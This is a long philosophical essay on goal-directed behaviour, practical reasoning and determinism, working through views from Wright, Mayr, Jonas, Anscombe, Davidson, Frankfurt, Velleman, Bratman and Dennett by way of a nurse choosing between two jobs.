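Suppose the nurse waits at the bus stop in the rain. Waiting tends to get her to her interview and also tends to get her wet, so both results meet the first condition. Only the interview meets the second, because she would not have waited if the bus had been going somewhere else, but she would have waited in dry weather. The second condition also distinguishes the two results in Scheffler's example of a cat whose pounce brings it both a mouse and the mouse's fleas. The cat pounces because pouncing tends to catch mice, not because it tends to bring fleas.

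The second condition predates Wright. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry argued that an event happens for the sake of its sequel only if it happens because it has that sequel and not another. Leading to the sequel is not enough, since cooling water tends towards ice but does not cool in order to freeze.

It is hard to see how a tendency to produce *G* could help to cause *B* when *G* has not happened yet. The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed changing the second condition to refer to the past, so that *B* occurs now because earlier instances of *B* tended to bring about *G*. This removes the difficulty. Eyes exist today because our ancestors' eyes helped them to see, and seeing helped them to have descendants. But the first *B* has no earlier instances. Koons objects that on Millikan's account a new adaptation has no function when it first appears, and that a newly invented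 widget has none until its success leads people to make more, even if it works exactly as its inventor planned.

Wright rejected the amendment. Koons defends him by arguing that the tendency of things like *B* to produce *G* is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help to explain present events. This removes the need for a history, but the timeless fact still has to make a difference to this agent now. Writing to both hospitals presumably always tended to produce shared posts, yet for most of the week that fact had no effect on the nurse.

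### Actions without a history

Suppose neither the nurse nor anyone she knows has ever proposed splitting a job. Taken literally, an account based on past success implies that she did not write her letter for any purpose, which is plainly wrong. Defenders of such accounts can look elsewhere for a history of success.

One way to explain a new behaviour is by the past success of behaviour of the same type. Most Pacific salmon return only once to the stream where they hatched, and die there, so the journey is new to each fish. But earlier salmon made the same kind of journey, and their success explains why this one sets out. Millikan extends the idea to results that have never occurred in any animal. She supposes that chameleons change colour to match their background, though real ones do so mainly to signal to each other and control their temperature. Such a chameleon might produce a colour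 pattern that no chameleon had displayed before. If its colour-changing mechanism had a long history of matching the skin to whatever was behind it, the new pattern would get its function from that mechanism.

A mechanism with a history can produce behaviour that looks like planning, even the first time it occurs. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which go round obstacles to reach their prey even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they appear to survey the ground before they start. The rule works for detours they have never taken, so a spider can take a new detour without having considered it as an option.

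The reply through types faces a problem when an action belongs to many types. The nurse's letter is an instance both of proposing a compromise, which has usually worked for her, and of asking an employer to make an exception, which has always failed. Both histories are real, but they don't determine which one explains the letter. If we choose "proposing a compromise" because that is how she saw it, then her view of the letter is part of the explanation. *From mechanisms to function*, a review of animal innovation, notes that many innovations develop through useful intermediate steps, especially when an animal puts an existing behaviour to a new use. It adds that behaviour can also change in large jumps, and for these it is harder to name the successful type in advance.

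Other defenders appeal to learning. B. F. Skinner held that purpose belongs to operant behaviour, which is behaviour made more or less frequent by its past consequences. Ringen's *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* finds limited support for this view in Charles Taylor's analysis. Epstein's *On the Orderliness of Behavioral Variability* (2014) defends a theory on which even behaviour that people call creative is orderly and predictable from moment to moment. If old habits combine in lawful ways, a sequence that nobody has performed before can still arise from past learning.

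*Operant Conditioning and Teleology* (1980) argues that conditioning is not a teleological explanation, and that its principle presupposes a teleological capacity in the animal and becomes superfluous once we admit that capacity. The claim of superfluity is too strong, since an animal may need both the capacity and conditioning. But an experiment that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson shows why past success is not enough to explain behaviour. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then spoils the food, for example by pairing it with illness away from the lever. A rat that goes on pressing is acting from habit, whereas a rat that stops was pressing for the food. Two such rats can have the same record of successful presses, but they differ in whether the food is a goal now and whether they connect the lever with it.

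That points towards the agent's beliefs. The nurse wrote her letter because she believed it might get her a shared post, and a belief can be false or be about an action nobody has performed. Suppose the city hospital had already hired someone else by the time she wrote. Her letter would not have tended to bring about a shared post, but she would still have written it in order to get one. So the example fails Wright's first condition, and his second condition describes what she *thought* the letter would do, not what it tended to do. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, likewise denies that intentional human action has the causal pattern Wright attributes to it.

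Appealing to beliefs therefore explains first-time actions best, but it turns Wright's analysis into something close to the account Richard Taylor gave in 1950. *For a science of layered mechanisms* distinguishes the functions that past selection has given our behaviour from the internal goals that regulate it now. The two can differ even in freshwater plankton, an example of Wright's that Okasha corrects. The plankton rise and sink to keep the light around them constant, but the behaviour probably survived because it keeps them away from predators. Past success can still explain why the nurse has a mind that forms beliefs about untried actions, while her present goals and beliefs explain why she wrote to two hospitals that evening.

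### Whose goal it is

Ice in a crack in a rock keeps the crack open, and the ice is there partly because it keeps the crack open. As Koons observes, this meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody thinks ice pursues a goal. The obvious explanation is that nothing can go well or badly for ice. Koons prefers to require that a thing's functions support one another in a largely harmonious system, as an organism's do and a frozen rock's do not. On either view, to decide whether behaviour has a goal, we have to know what kind of thing is behaving as well as what it does.

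The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that behaviour is goal-directed when a program guides it. On his view, the salmon's DNA contains instructions, shaped by natural selection, that start its journey and encode where it should end. The program exists before the fish sets out, so no future event has to cause the journey. A falling rock also has an endpoint, but only external forces take it there. Mayr distinguished "closed" programs, which the genes fix completely, from "open" ones, which an animal can modify with information it acquires. He thought that most complex animal behaviour came from open programs, and he used "purposive" only for behaviour in which the animal has a mental representation of its goal.

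An open program can explain the salmon's first and only journey quite well. The fish finds its home stream largely by a smell it learned when young, and its genes could supply the instruction to follow that smell. For the nurse, the program would have to take in information about two hospitals, a mother and a mortgage, and this acquired information would explain almost everything. The biology is also a problem. Okasha calls the genetic program "at best a metaphor", because genes constantly respond to their surroundings and their effects often depend on those surroundings.

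A different objection, from Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*, is that Mayr treats any goal *inside* an organism as the organism's own. If a mutation changes the instructions, then on Mayr's view the organism has a new goal, however disastrous. We could call the mutation an error only by treating natural selection as the author of the instructions, and then the goal would belong to natural selection rather than to the organism. The salmon would be in the same position as the torpedo, which also carries its instructions inside it. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* points out that accounts based on a history of selection apply only imperfectly to artificial systems, because engineers do the selecting.

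The philosopher Hans Jonas had made the underlying point against cybernetics in 1953. Nahas reconstructs his argument from the example of a ship. When a pilot steers by instruments, we ascribe the purpose to the pilot, not to some larger creature made of pilot and ship. If a feedback mechanism replaces the pilot, and the purpose consists in the circuit between sensing and steering, we should ascribe the purpose to the mechanism and the ship together. But then we should also have ascribed it to the pilot and the ship together, which Jonas thought was obviously wrong. The pilot holds the ship steady as a means to some further end, which a description of inputs and outputs leaves out.

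We might ignore the pilot's ends if he is only following orders, but then we need to explain the commander's, or someone else's if the commander also has orders. Jonas thought the regress could stop only at "the ends by which we live". He traced these to a need every organism has. A stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it, whereas an organism must keep taking in matter and energy or die. So an organism has something to lose, unlike a thermostat that lets the room get cold.

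Powers's hierarchy of control loops also stops at conditions of survival, so he and Jonas agree about where the regress ends but disagree about whether a feedback loop with such a condition at the top already has a need. Jonas's example shows that feedback alone does not give a system a goal of its own, since the pilot and his replacement steer in the same way but only one of them has a stake in the voyage. The example leaves open whether a machine could have such a goal. If someone built a machine that had to find its own fuel and replace its own decaying parts, Jonas would need a further argument to deny that it had needs. His further argument, which is harder to assess, is that we recognise purpose in other organisms only because we know it from our own experience, so a disembodied observer would miss it.

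### Living organisation and ways of life

Nahas compares two current attempts to say what makes a goal an organism's own. The autonomy account, developed by the philosopher of biology Matteo Mossio and others, bases an organism's own goals on how living things maintain themselves. The heart pumps blood to the tissues, including the heart muscle, and those tissues keep the body alive and the heart beating. So the heart continues to exist partly because of what it does. This is Wright's second condition again, but the relevant history is within one organism's lifetime rather than its ancestors'.

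This account still relies on history, though a shorter one. Suppose a sick ape chews a bitter leaf for the first time and recovers. The leaf's effect helps to explain why the ape is still alive next week, and perhaps why it chews the leaf again. It cannot explain the first mouthful, which came before any effect. The account also has trouble with actions that do not maintain the agent, such as the salmon's fatal journey upstream. Its defenders can reply that the self-maintaining system includes the line of descent, but that reply is harder to apply to a firefighter who runs into a burning house to save a stranger.

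van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, looks for a process that operates in the present. He proposes that organisms contain a physiological or neural process that mimics their own fitness and changes how much they vary accordingly. If the internal estimate falls, for instance, an organism might try out more changes. This resembles Ashby's homeostat, which reset itself at random when its variables left their limits, except that the organism responds to an estimate of how well it is doing overall. Such a process could explain why the ape tries *something* new when it is ill. Why it tries that leaf is another matter.

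The ecological account, whose best-known defender is Denis Walsh, starts from what an organism does. Walsh treats an agent as a system that pursues goals by responding to the opportunities and dangers its surroundings present. Water gives a fish a way to escape but can drown a cat. On this account, a goal explains an action by showing why it was appropriate in the circumstances, which is different from giving its causal history. First-time actions therefore pose no special problem. In the flooded maze, the rat went through the water because that was a way to reach the food.

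According to Nahas, the autonomy account concentrates on how it is physically possible for a system to have its own goals, but takes a narrower view of what those goals can explain. The ecological account better shows how much they explain, but may leave unclear which systems have them. To fill these gaps, he argues that agents are systems that pursue a *way of life*. An organism's many activities fit together across its life cycle, so that a bird's nest-building, singing and migration all belong to living as that kind of bird. This handles the torpedo example better than Mayr's answer does, because a torpedo's steering is not part of any life. It does less to explain how an organism recognises a possibility in its surroundings that it has never come across.

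### Having goals and choosing among them

A bacterium has goals of its own on both accounts, because it maintains itself and responds to what its surroundings offer. When a source of food lies near a source of poison, the combined signals from its receptors determine how long it swims before changing direction. Its behaviour resolves a conflict between two of its goals, but the bacterium has not considered anything, so having goals of its own is not enough for deliberate choice.

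Deliberate choice also does not require that the goals be one's own, at least when the choice is only about means. A pilot ordered to land supplies by nightfall may carefully compare three landing places before choosing one, even if he does not care about the supplies. Jonas would say this pilot is acting as a robot. The pilot is serving someone else's end, but he is also weighing options, which the bacterium never does.

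Having goals of one's own seems more important when someone revises an end. It would be odd for the pilot to conclude that the commander's goal no longer mattered to the commander. Only the commander can give up that goal, just as only the nurse can stop caring about paying off her flat. But the concern with staying alive, which Jonas used to end the regress, doesn't help her choose between the jobs, since she will stay alive in either.

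Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon, two French philosophers whom Nahas groups with Jonas, thought that organisms also create goals. Canguilhem, who had trained in medicine, described illness as a change to a new norm of life, in which the patient tolerates less variation than before. Simondon held that stability is only a means for an organism, which must sometimes invent new internal structures instead of preserving its old ones. Both described a real capacity that a simple thermostat lacks. But a body does not choose the new norm it settles into after an illness, and the homeostat also found new settings without choosing them.

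A way of life is more useful to the nurse in choosing a job than bare survival. She has been a devoted daughter for years, and a job ten minutes from her mother fits that life better than one in the city. But she could also build a coherent life in the city, with new friends, more money and a visit home every month. Nahas's account can explain why each job would suit one of these lives. If she is deciding which life to lead, the fact that she already leads one of them is a consideration for her to weigh, and she may decide that it matters very little.

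## Practical reasoning and the causes of action

To weigh a consideration is to treat it as counting for or against doing something. A cold room makes a thermostat switch on the heating, but the thermostat does not treat the cold as a reason to do so. Philosophers call thinking that weighs reasons and concludes in action *practical reasoning*. Aristotle limits its scope in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end, looks for something that would bring it about, then for something that would bring *that* about, and so on.

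The search stops at something the person can do directly. The nurse wants to see more of her mother, which she could do by working nearby. She could work nearby by accepting the offer, and accept it by sending an email, which she can do whenever she likes. Aristotle accordingly defines choice in *Book 3* of the same work as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

Aristotle describes deliberation as a search for the means to an end. Such a search can reject a course of action before anyone has tried it, which Ashby's homeostat could not do, but its end is as fixed as a thermostat's setting. Some translators write "what brings about ends" instead of "means", and many readers take the Greek phrase to include working out what an end such as health consists in. Whether people can deliberate about their ultimate ends is also disputed.

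### The question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe revived Aristotle's subject of practical reasoning in her book *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Why? He is working a pump. Why? He is filling the water tank of a house. Why? He has found out that the water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people who live there. If the pump also squeaks and he says he hadn't noticed, the question does not apply to his making that noise.

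Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Intention*, points out that these answers reverse the order in which the man would have reasoned, starting from the killing and working back to his arm. Thompson also describes Anscombe's contrast between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If list and basket differ, the shopper should change the basket, but the detective should change his own list. A thermostat has something like both relations to the world, since the heating changes the room to match the dial and the thermometer changes to match the room. So this contrast does not by itself distinguish reasoning from feedback.

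Anscombe's account of how premises support an action comes closer to doing so. In *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, Small quotes her complaint that philosophers treat practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such". Ordinary reasoning is meant to show that a proposition is true, whereas for Anscombe practical reasoning ends in an action, and its premises show the point of that action.

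Premises can show the point of an action without compelling it. Suppose the nurse reasons that she needs a job near her mother, that the hospital ten minutes away has offered her one, and so she will accept. A job at the clinic next door would also serve her purpose, and she could take it instead without contradicting herself. New information can also undermine her reasoning, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn. If she learns that the ward will close in the spring, she has good reason not to accept, although both premises are still true.

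### Reasons as causes

Suppose the nurse has two reasons to write to the city hospital. She wants a shared post, and she would enjoy annoying a manager there who dislikes unusual requests. Either reason would make sense of the letter, but she may have written it for only one of them. If so, what makes that one the reason she wrote it?

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints his 1963 answer that the reason the nurse acted on is the one that caused her to act. Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. They argued that causal claims depend on general laws, which we learn by induction, whereas we usually know why someone acted without knowing any such law. Davidson replied that one event can cause another even if no law connects them under the descriptions we give them. He later argued that strict laws cover the events when we describe them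 physically, but not when we describe them in terms of beliefs and desires. On this view, physical laws might determine that the nurse will write a letter, even though no strict psychological law connects her reasons with writing one.

According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013), the theory holds that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson counts moral views and economic prejudices, as well as desires, as favourable attitudes. Richard Taylor had used much the same elements in 1950, and Davidson added the argument that the "because" in such explanations is causal.

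Davidson holds that causes are events, but wanting something is a state that can last for years. The cause must therefore be the *onset* of a state, such as noticing something. The nurse had wanted both money and time with her mother all week. On the evening of the letter, she also began to believe that the hospitals might share her. Davidson's theory counts the onset of this belief as a cause of the letter, but does not explain why the idea occurred to her.

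Davidson also saw that a reason's strength as a cause can differ from how good the agent judges it to be. The nurse might judge that her mother matters more and still take the city job. In the earlier model of two competing control loops, this choice would mean only that the money loop was stronger, and the model does not represent the judgement she acted against.

### The climber

Davidson himself raised the most famous difficulty for his theory in a 1973 essay. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and desire so unnerve him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His reasons both favoured and caused what happened. But Davidson points out, in a passage quoted in *On deviant causal chains*, that the climber may never have chosen to loosen his hold and may not have done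 it intentionally.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also come after the action. For example, someone shoots at an enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. In 1963 Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for acting intentionally. By 1973 he had concluded that freedom to act is a causal power that nobody can analyse without using the notion of intention.

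The climber has lost control of his hands, which suggests that the theory leaves out control. In 1978 Harry Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, whatever came before it. Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill. The driver may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to intervene if something goes wrong. Frankfurt explicitly mentions negative feedback as the trigger for such a correction. He also requires that whatever explains the disturbance not explain the correction, which is close to the condition Nagel used to exclude the marble in the bowl.

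This account can use Powers's test for a controlled quantity to distinguish a climber who lets go of the rope intentionally from one who is unnerved. Their fingers move in the same way, but they would respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose the rope catches on the climber's glove as his fingers open. If he were letting go intentionally, he would shake the rope free. The unnerved climber would not, and might be very relieved that it had caught.

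Guidance is also compatible with determinism. Di Nucci suggests treating the ability to intervene as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. The driver can have this disposition even if the past and the laws of nature ensure that he will never need to intervene.

The pupils of our eyes adjust to changes in the light, but nobody thinks that we perform an action each time they do. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes guidance by the person from guidance by a mechanism inside the person, though it is hard to say how they differ. *Agency* (2024) describes action as a nest of control systems, much like Powers's hierarchy, ranging from clearly deterministic to clearly volitional. That would explain why the pupils' adjustment is not an action, since it belongs near the bottom. It does not explain why guidance by a system high enough in the nest counts as guidance by the person.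 *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds existing versions of Frankfurt's theory problematic and recommends Anscombe's approach because she treats actions and mere movements as different in kind from the start.

### Where the feedback goes

Frankfurt offered guidance as an alternative to causal theories, but Bishop built feedback into a causal theory in *Natural Agency* (1989). He first required sensitivity, meaning that the movement must depend on the detailed content of the intention. This requirement alone excludes the climber whose nerves loosen his grip, because they would have loosened it in the same way if he had intended to let go with one hand or on a count of three.

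Cases involving a second agent are harder to handle. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's brain to learn which movement he intends, then stimulates his nerves to produce exactly that movement. The movement is sensitive to the intention, but Peacocke thought it was not the patient's action. He proposed that no causal chain leading to an action may run through another person's intentions. Bishop replied with the case of an assistant who holds together two wires that connect a patient's damaged nerves. This chain also runs through another person's intentions, yet the patient seems to move his own arm.

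Bishop thought the difference lay in the feedback. In Peacocke's example there is "a servo-system functioning to match the agent's intention all right", but information about the arm's position goes back to the neurophysiologist. The assistant only holds the wires, so the patient still receives that information and corrects the movement. Bishop required any feedback to return to the agent's own central mental processes "if to anyone's". This condition applies only where there is feedback, so it doesn't rule out actions as quick as the frog's strike. Identifying who receives the signals also partly answers Jonas's question about whose purpose a steering mechanism serves.

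In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Jesús Aguilar objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient. Both brains would then receive it, and Bishop's condition would no longer distinguish the two examples. We might reply that if the neurophysiologist relays everything faithfully in both directions, he does little more than a nerve does, and the patient is acting. But it is still troubling that he decides each time whether to relay the signal. Bishop's condition doesn't address this, because it concerns only where the information goes.

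A different objection does not involve a second agent. Mirrors or false images might show a person what looks like her own arm moving as she intends. In a 1963 experiment by T. I. Nielsen, people unknowingly watched someone else's hand move in step with their own and strongly believed that they were moving it. If a person relies on a false image while her arm moves as she intends, feedback reaches her own brain, but the match between arm and intention may be luck. Aguilar thinks Bishop would have to require that the information come from the movement itself "in the right way", which is the phrase the theory was supposed to explain.

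The repair also applies only after someone has formed an intention. Suppose the nurse's wish to be near her mother, and her belief that the nearby job would achieve this, make her so anxious that she settles on that job just to stop thinking. She then writes a careful acceptance, corrects a spelling mistake and checks the address. Her writing is sensitive to her intention, and all the feedback goes to her, but the deviation came earlier, between her reasons and her decision. Feedback can correct her movements to fit her intention, but she has no such intention before she decides, so the standard for the decision itself would have to be something like "whatever my reasons best support".

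### The missing agent

David Velleman proposed that people want to meet such a standard. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he describes going to settle a minor difference with an old friend. Offhand remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. He later realises that grievances built up over weeks had led him to want to end the friendship. His desires caused his behaviour and made sense of it, but he feels like saying, "It was my resentment speaking, not I." Velleman concluded that explaining action as a chain of beliefs, desires and movements leaves out the agent. Replying to critics in *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he writes that being motivated "does not in itself entail responding to anything as a justification".

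He looked for a mental state that does what we expect an agent to do, which is to reflect on competing motives and side with one of them, without adding a soul or an uncaused self to the causal chain. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose the nurse's desire for money has a strength of 6 and her concern for her mother a strength of 5. With only these two motives, she acts on the desire for money. If she judges that her mother is the better reason, and her desire to act on reasons has a strength of 3, that strength is added to her concern for her mother, which then outweighs the desire for money by 8 to 6. When she is exhausted and her desire to act on reasons has fallen to 0.5, the desire for money is stronger by 6 to 5.5, and she may feel that greed got the better of *her*.

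Velleman argues that an agent's desire to act on reasons represents her more than her greed does. She can step back from her greed and ask whether it gives her a good reason to act. If she tries to do the same with her desire to act on reasons, she is again asking for a reason, and so is still moved by that desire. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2014) develops this idea into the thesis that action has a constitutive aim, something that counts as success in any action.

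In cybernetic terms, Velleman adds a higher loop that adjusts the strengths of lower motives, and its reference value is doing what the agent's reasons best support. This addresses the case of the nurse who decided in a panic, because her decision did not come from this loop. She did not choose this reference value, just as she did not choose the highest ones in Powers's theory. But no sensor can measure how well a job fits someone's reasons, as one can measure body temperature. The loop can only work if something else has already assessed the reasons, and we still need an account of how that happens.

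Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks it is a mistake to search for a state that plays the part of an agent. Such a state, she writes, comes "too little too late": too little because agents are full-sized human beings, not occupants of their minds, and too late because the human being was already involved in the causes of the action. She also doubts that a special ingredient separates real action from defective action. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper before catching her bus is not expressing deep values or deliberating much, but her agency is not defective.

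On Hornsby's own account, someone intentionally raises her arm if she tries to raise it and thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, so that the arm rises because she tried. The neurophysiologist's patient does not exercise this capacity, because the neurophysiologist intervenes first. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, since it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise it, but she does not intend it as an analysis.

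Hornsby is surely right that the nurse chooses, and not some part of the nurse. People digest food without having a small digester among the enzymes in their stomachs, and they can likewise choose without having a small chooser inside them. But Hornsby also claims that no combination of mental states and events could constitute a person's doing something. Her argument shows convincingly that a description of these states and events can leave out the person, which is not enough on its own to establish the further claim. A description of every stone in a wall can also leave out the wall, even though the stones make up the wall.

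### Plans as problems and filters

In Michael Bratman's theory, intentions play a role long before anyone acts. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) present the theory as a design for an artificial agent. They start from the fact that deliberation takes time. If an agent recalculated the best possible action at every moment, the world would change before it finished. The agent therefore has to settle some questions and leave them settled.

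Someone who has planned to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there, can ignore invitations that would make her miss it, and can assume in her other planning that she will be there. As *The Stability of Intentions* puts it, earlier intentions "pose problems for further deliberation" and provide "a filter of admissibility on options". A plan can be partial. Someone who intends to buy a book need not yet have decided between paying in cash and paying by card, though if she spends all her cash at lunch, she will have to pay by card.

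Bratman and colleagues divide practical reasoning among several components. One uses a library of recipes for action to find means to ends the agent already intends. Another generates options when it detects a change in the surroundings. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates about the rest. Because plans can be wrong, an override lets some conflicting options through, and the agent then reconsiders the plan.

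They illustrate the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a blank screen and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds a slightly better tube already there and ignores it, because comparing the two would take time needed for other repairs. Rosie then does something that deliberation would have rejected, but this is not a flaw in the design. A designer also could not make Rosie deliberate exactly when it will lead to a worthwhile change. A robot that could tell this in advance might as well change its plan without deliberating.

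The nurse's choice shows how far existing intentions can filter options. Suppose she already intends to pay off her flat by forty and to cook for her mother three evenings a week. The first requires a salary of at least £2,300 a month, and she can manage the second only on days when she works nearby. Full-time, the nearby job pays £2,000 a month and the city job £3,000.

| Option | Monthly pay | Evenings with her mother | Result of the filter |
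|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby job | £2,000 | 5 | Removed, pay too low |
| City job | £3,000 | 0 | Removed, too few evenings |
| Shared post, three days nearby | £2,400 | 3 | Kept |

Until she thinks of the shared post, the last row is missing and the filter removes every option. An override might then make her reconsider the flat or the evenings. She could reason correctly about which to give up and still not discover that the shared post would let her keep both.

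She can infer a good deal about a solution from her plans. If *x* is the share of her week that she works nearby, the evenings require *x* to be at least 0.6. Her pay is 3,000 − 1,000*x*, so the flat requires *x* to be at most 0.7. In a five-day week, three is the only whole number of days that satisfies both. Once she sees that a job can be divided, her existing intentions almost determine the proposal, but the filter can only test options that have already come up.

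The other components might supply the missing row. If the nurse's library contains the recipe "when two commitments compete for your time, offer each a part", the component that looks for means could produce the shared post. We would then want to know how she came by the recipe and why she didn't apply it on Monday. The component that responds to changes helps less, because her surroundings may not have changed on the evening she had the idea. Bratman and colleagues list procedures for proposing new options among the design problems their architecture leaves open. They also observe that decision theory takes the competing alternatives as given.

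### What a mechanism would have to do

A satellite navigation system does much of what Aristotle described as deliberation. It starts with a destination, compares possible routes, and ends with a turn the driver can make now. If a road closes, it keeps the destination and looks for another route, much as Bratman's planner would. But suppose the driver is going to a wedding and hears that the couple have cancelled it. The system's information about the roads is still true, and it goes on giving directions, although the driver no longer has a reason to make the journey.

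To reason in Anscombe's sense, a mechanism would have to represent an action as having a point and be ready to give up the action when that point disappears. For Davidson, this representation would also have to cause the action, and his climber example shows that it must do so in a controlled way. Velleman would also require that the mechanism's assessment of its reasons be able to correct its strongest motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories on which behaviour counts as full-fledged action, rather than "mere activity", only if the reasons for it have a particular logical form.

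None of these requirements obviously excludes a deterministic mechanism. Hornsby would deny that a list of internal states could satisfy them, but her requirement that a whole agent exercise its capacities includes no condition on whether physics fixes the outcome. A mechanism could also meet all the requirements while choosing only among jobs that somebody else had listed.

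## The case that determinism leaves choice intact

According to an ancient puzzle called the Idle Argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. Cicero reports that Chrysippus answered that the two events may be fated together, so that you recover *by* calling the doctor. Compatibilists make the same point about deliberation. If the past and the laws of nature fixed the nurse's letter long before she was born, they fixed it through her week of thinking.

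This point is strongest as a claim about explanation. To explain an action, we look for what made the difference to it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) says a mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. The nurse believed that the hospitals might share her, and this belief passes the test. Without it she would not have written, and with it she would have written even if it had rained that evening. The exact pattern of firing in her brain fails the test, because if one neuron had fired a moment later, that pattern would have been absent, but she would still have had the belief and written the letter.

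The test does not depend on whether earlier events fixed the belief, so deliberation can explain the letter in a deterministic world as well as in any other. Some people who reject compatibilism accept this much. In *Free Will: Real or Illusion* (2020), a debate with List, Gregg Caruso denies that we have free will but grants that people pursue goals, that their intentions sometimes cause what they do, and that they make choices in some sense. He denies that anyone truly deserves praise or blame for the result.

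### Determined and inevitable

Daniel Dennett, who defended compatibilism in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003), thought that people fear determinism partly because they confuse "determined" with "inevitable". "Inevitable" means unavoidable, and some things can avoid much more than others. A stone cannot avoid anything, but an animal with eyes can duck when a brick comes towards it, and a person who foresees a harm ten years away can start avoiding it now. If the world is deterministic, the past fixed both the throw and the animal's response, but the animal still avoided the brick by ducking.

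Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rule leaves nothing to chance, but patterns of cells can move across the grid, collide and destroy one another. Dennett argued that a designer could build patterns that detect a coming collision and get out of the way, so there would be avoidance in a deterministic world.

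Dennett argued that someone who ducks a brick avoids it even if the past determined that they would duck. On his account, to avoid a blow is to prevent one that *would* have landed if you had not reacted. One objection is that if the past determined the ducking, the brick was never going to hit anyone, so nobody avoided anything. Dennett replied that nobody can change what is going to happen, even in a world full of chance, because whatever happens is what was going to happen. His account of avoiding seems right, but it also applies to a torpedo that steers round a rock. It therefore explains the pursuit of a goal but does not yet explain the weighing of one goal against another.

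Choice seems to require that the agent could have done something else. Dennett took different views of this at different times. In *Elbow Room* he discussed Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. Dennett concluded that Luther acted freely because he was the author of his act, even if he could not have acted otherwise. List, by contrast, thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values that Luther was not prepared to give up.

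In a 2002 paper with Christopher Taylor, Dennett instead argued that people in a deterministic world often could have done otherwise. They started from an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. Taylor and Dennett thought that holding the conditions exactly the same was the wrong test. If the world is deterministic and we replay the putt a thousand times from the same state, it misses every time, however good the golfer is. To find out whether he could have holed it, we would change the conditions slightly, perhaps by moving the ball an inch or letting the wind drop a little. If he then holes nine putts out of ten, he had the ability to hole the one he missed.

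In this broad sense, the city job was possible for the nurse if she would have taken it after a slightly different Tuesday. A critic will object that we have only learned about other Tuesdays. Van Inwagen's consequence argument, for instance, starts from the actual past, which nobody now controls. Dennett had a good reason to set aside the exact past, since nobody is ever in exactly the same state twice. A golfer who wants to improve needs to know how he putts across a range of similar conditions. But someone may ask whether the nurse could have done otherwise *that week* without any interest in improving her, and the broad sense of "possible" doesn't answer that question.

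### What a deliberator has to believe

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen argued that anyone who deliberates between two actions shows that she believes she can do either. A determinist who deliberates would therefore contradict herself, because she also believes that the past has ruled out all but one of her options. Van Inwagen's example is a room with two doors, one of which you believe is locked, though you have no idea which. You can wonder which door to try first, but it is hard to see how you could deliberate about which door to leave by.

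Tomis Kapitan in 1986, and later Derk Pereboom, proposed weaker conditions. Put roughly, a person can rationally deliberate between two actions if she meets both of these:

- She is not certain which of them she will do, and as far as she can tell, each is consistent with everything she takes as settled.
- She believes that her deliberation will make the difference, so that if she judged the first action best she would do it, and likewise for the second.

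A determinist can meet both. The nurse may believe that the past and the laws allow only one of the two jobs, that she does not know which, and that she will take whichever job she judges better. These three beliefs are consistent with each other. They conflict only with a fourth belief, that the past and the laws leave both jobs open, and van Inwagen has to show that deliberating commits her to this fourth belief.

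His example of the two doors does not show this, because it also fails Pereboom's second condition. You do not believe that you would leave by the left door if you decided to, since it may be locked. Suppose instead you know that a machine has read your brain, worked out which door you are going to choose, and locked the other one. Whichever door you decide on will open, so you can sensibly consider whether the left one leads to the car park, even though you believe that one of the doors is already locked. You could not deliberate in the original example because your decision might have had no effect.

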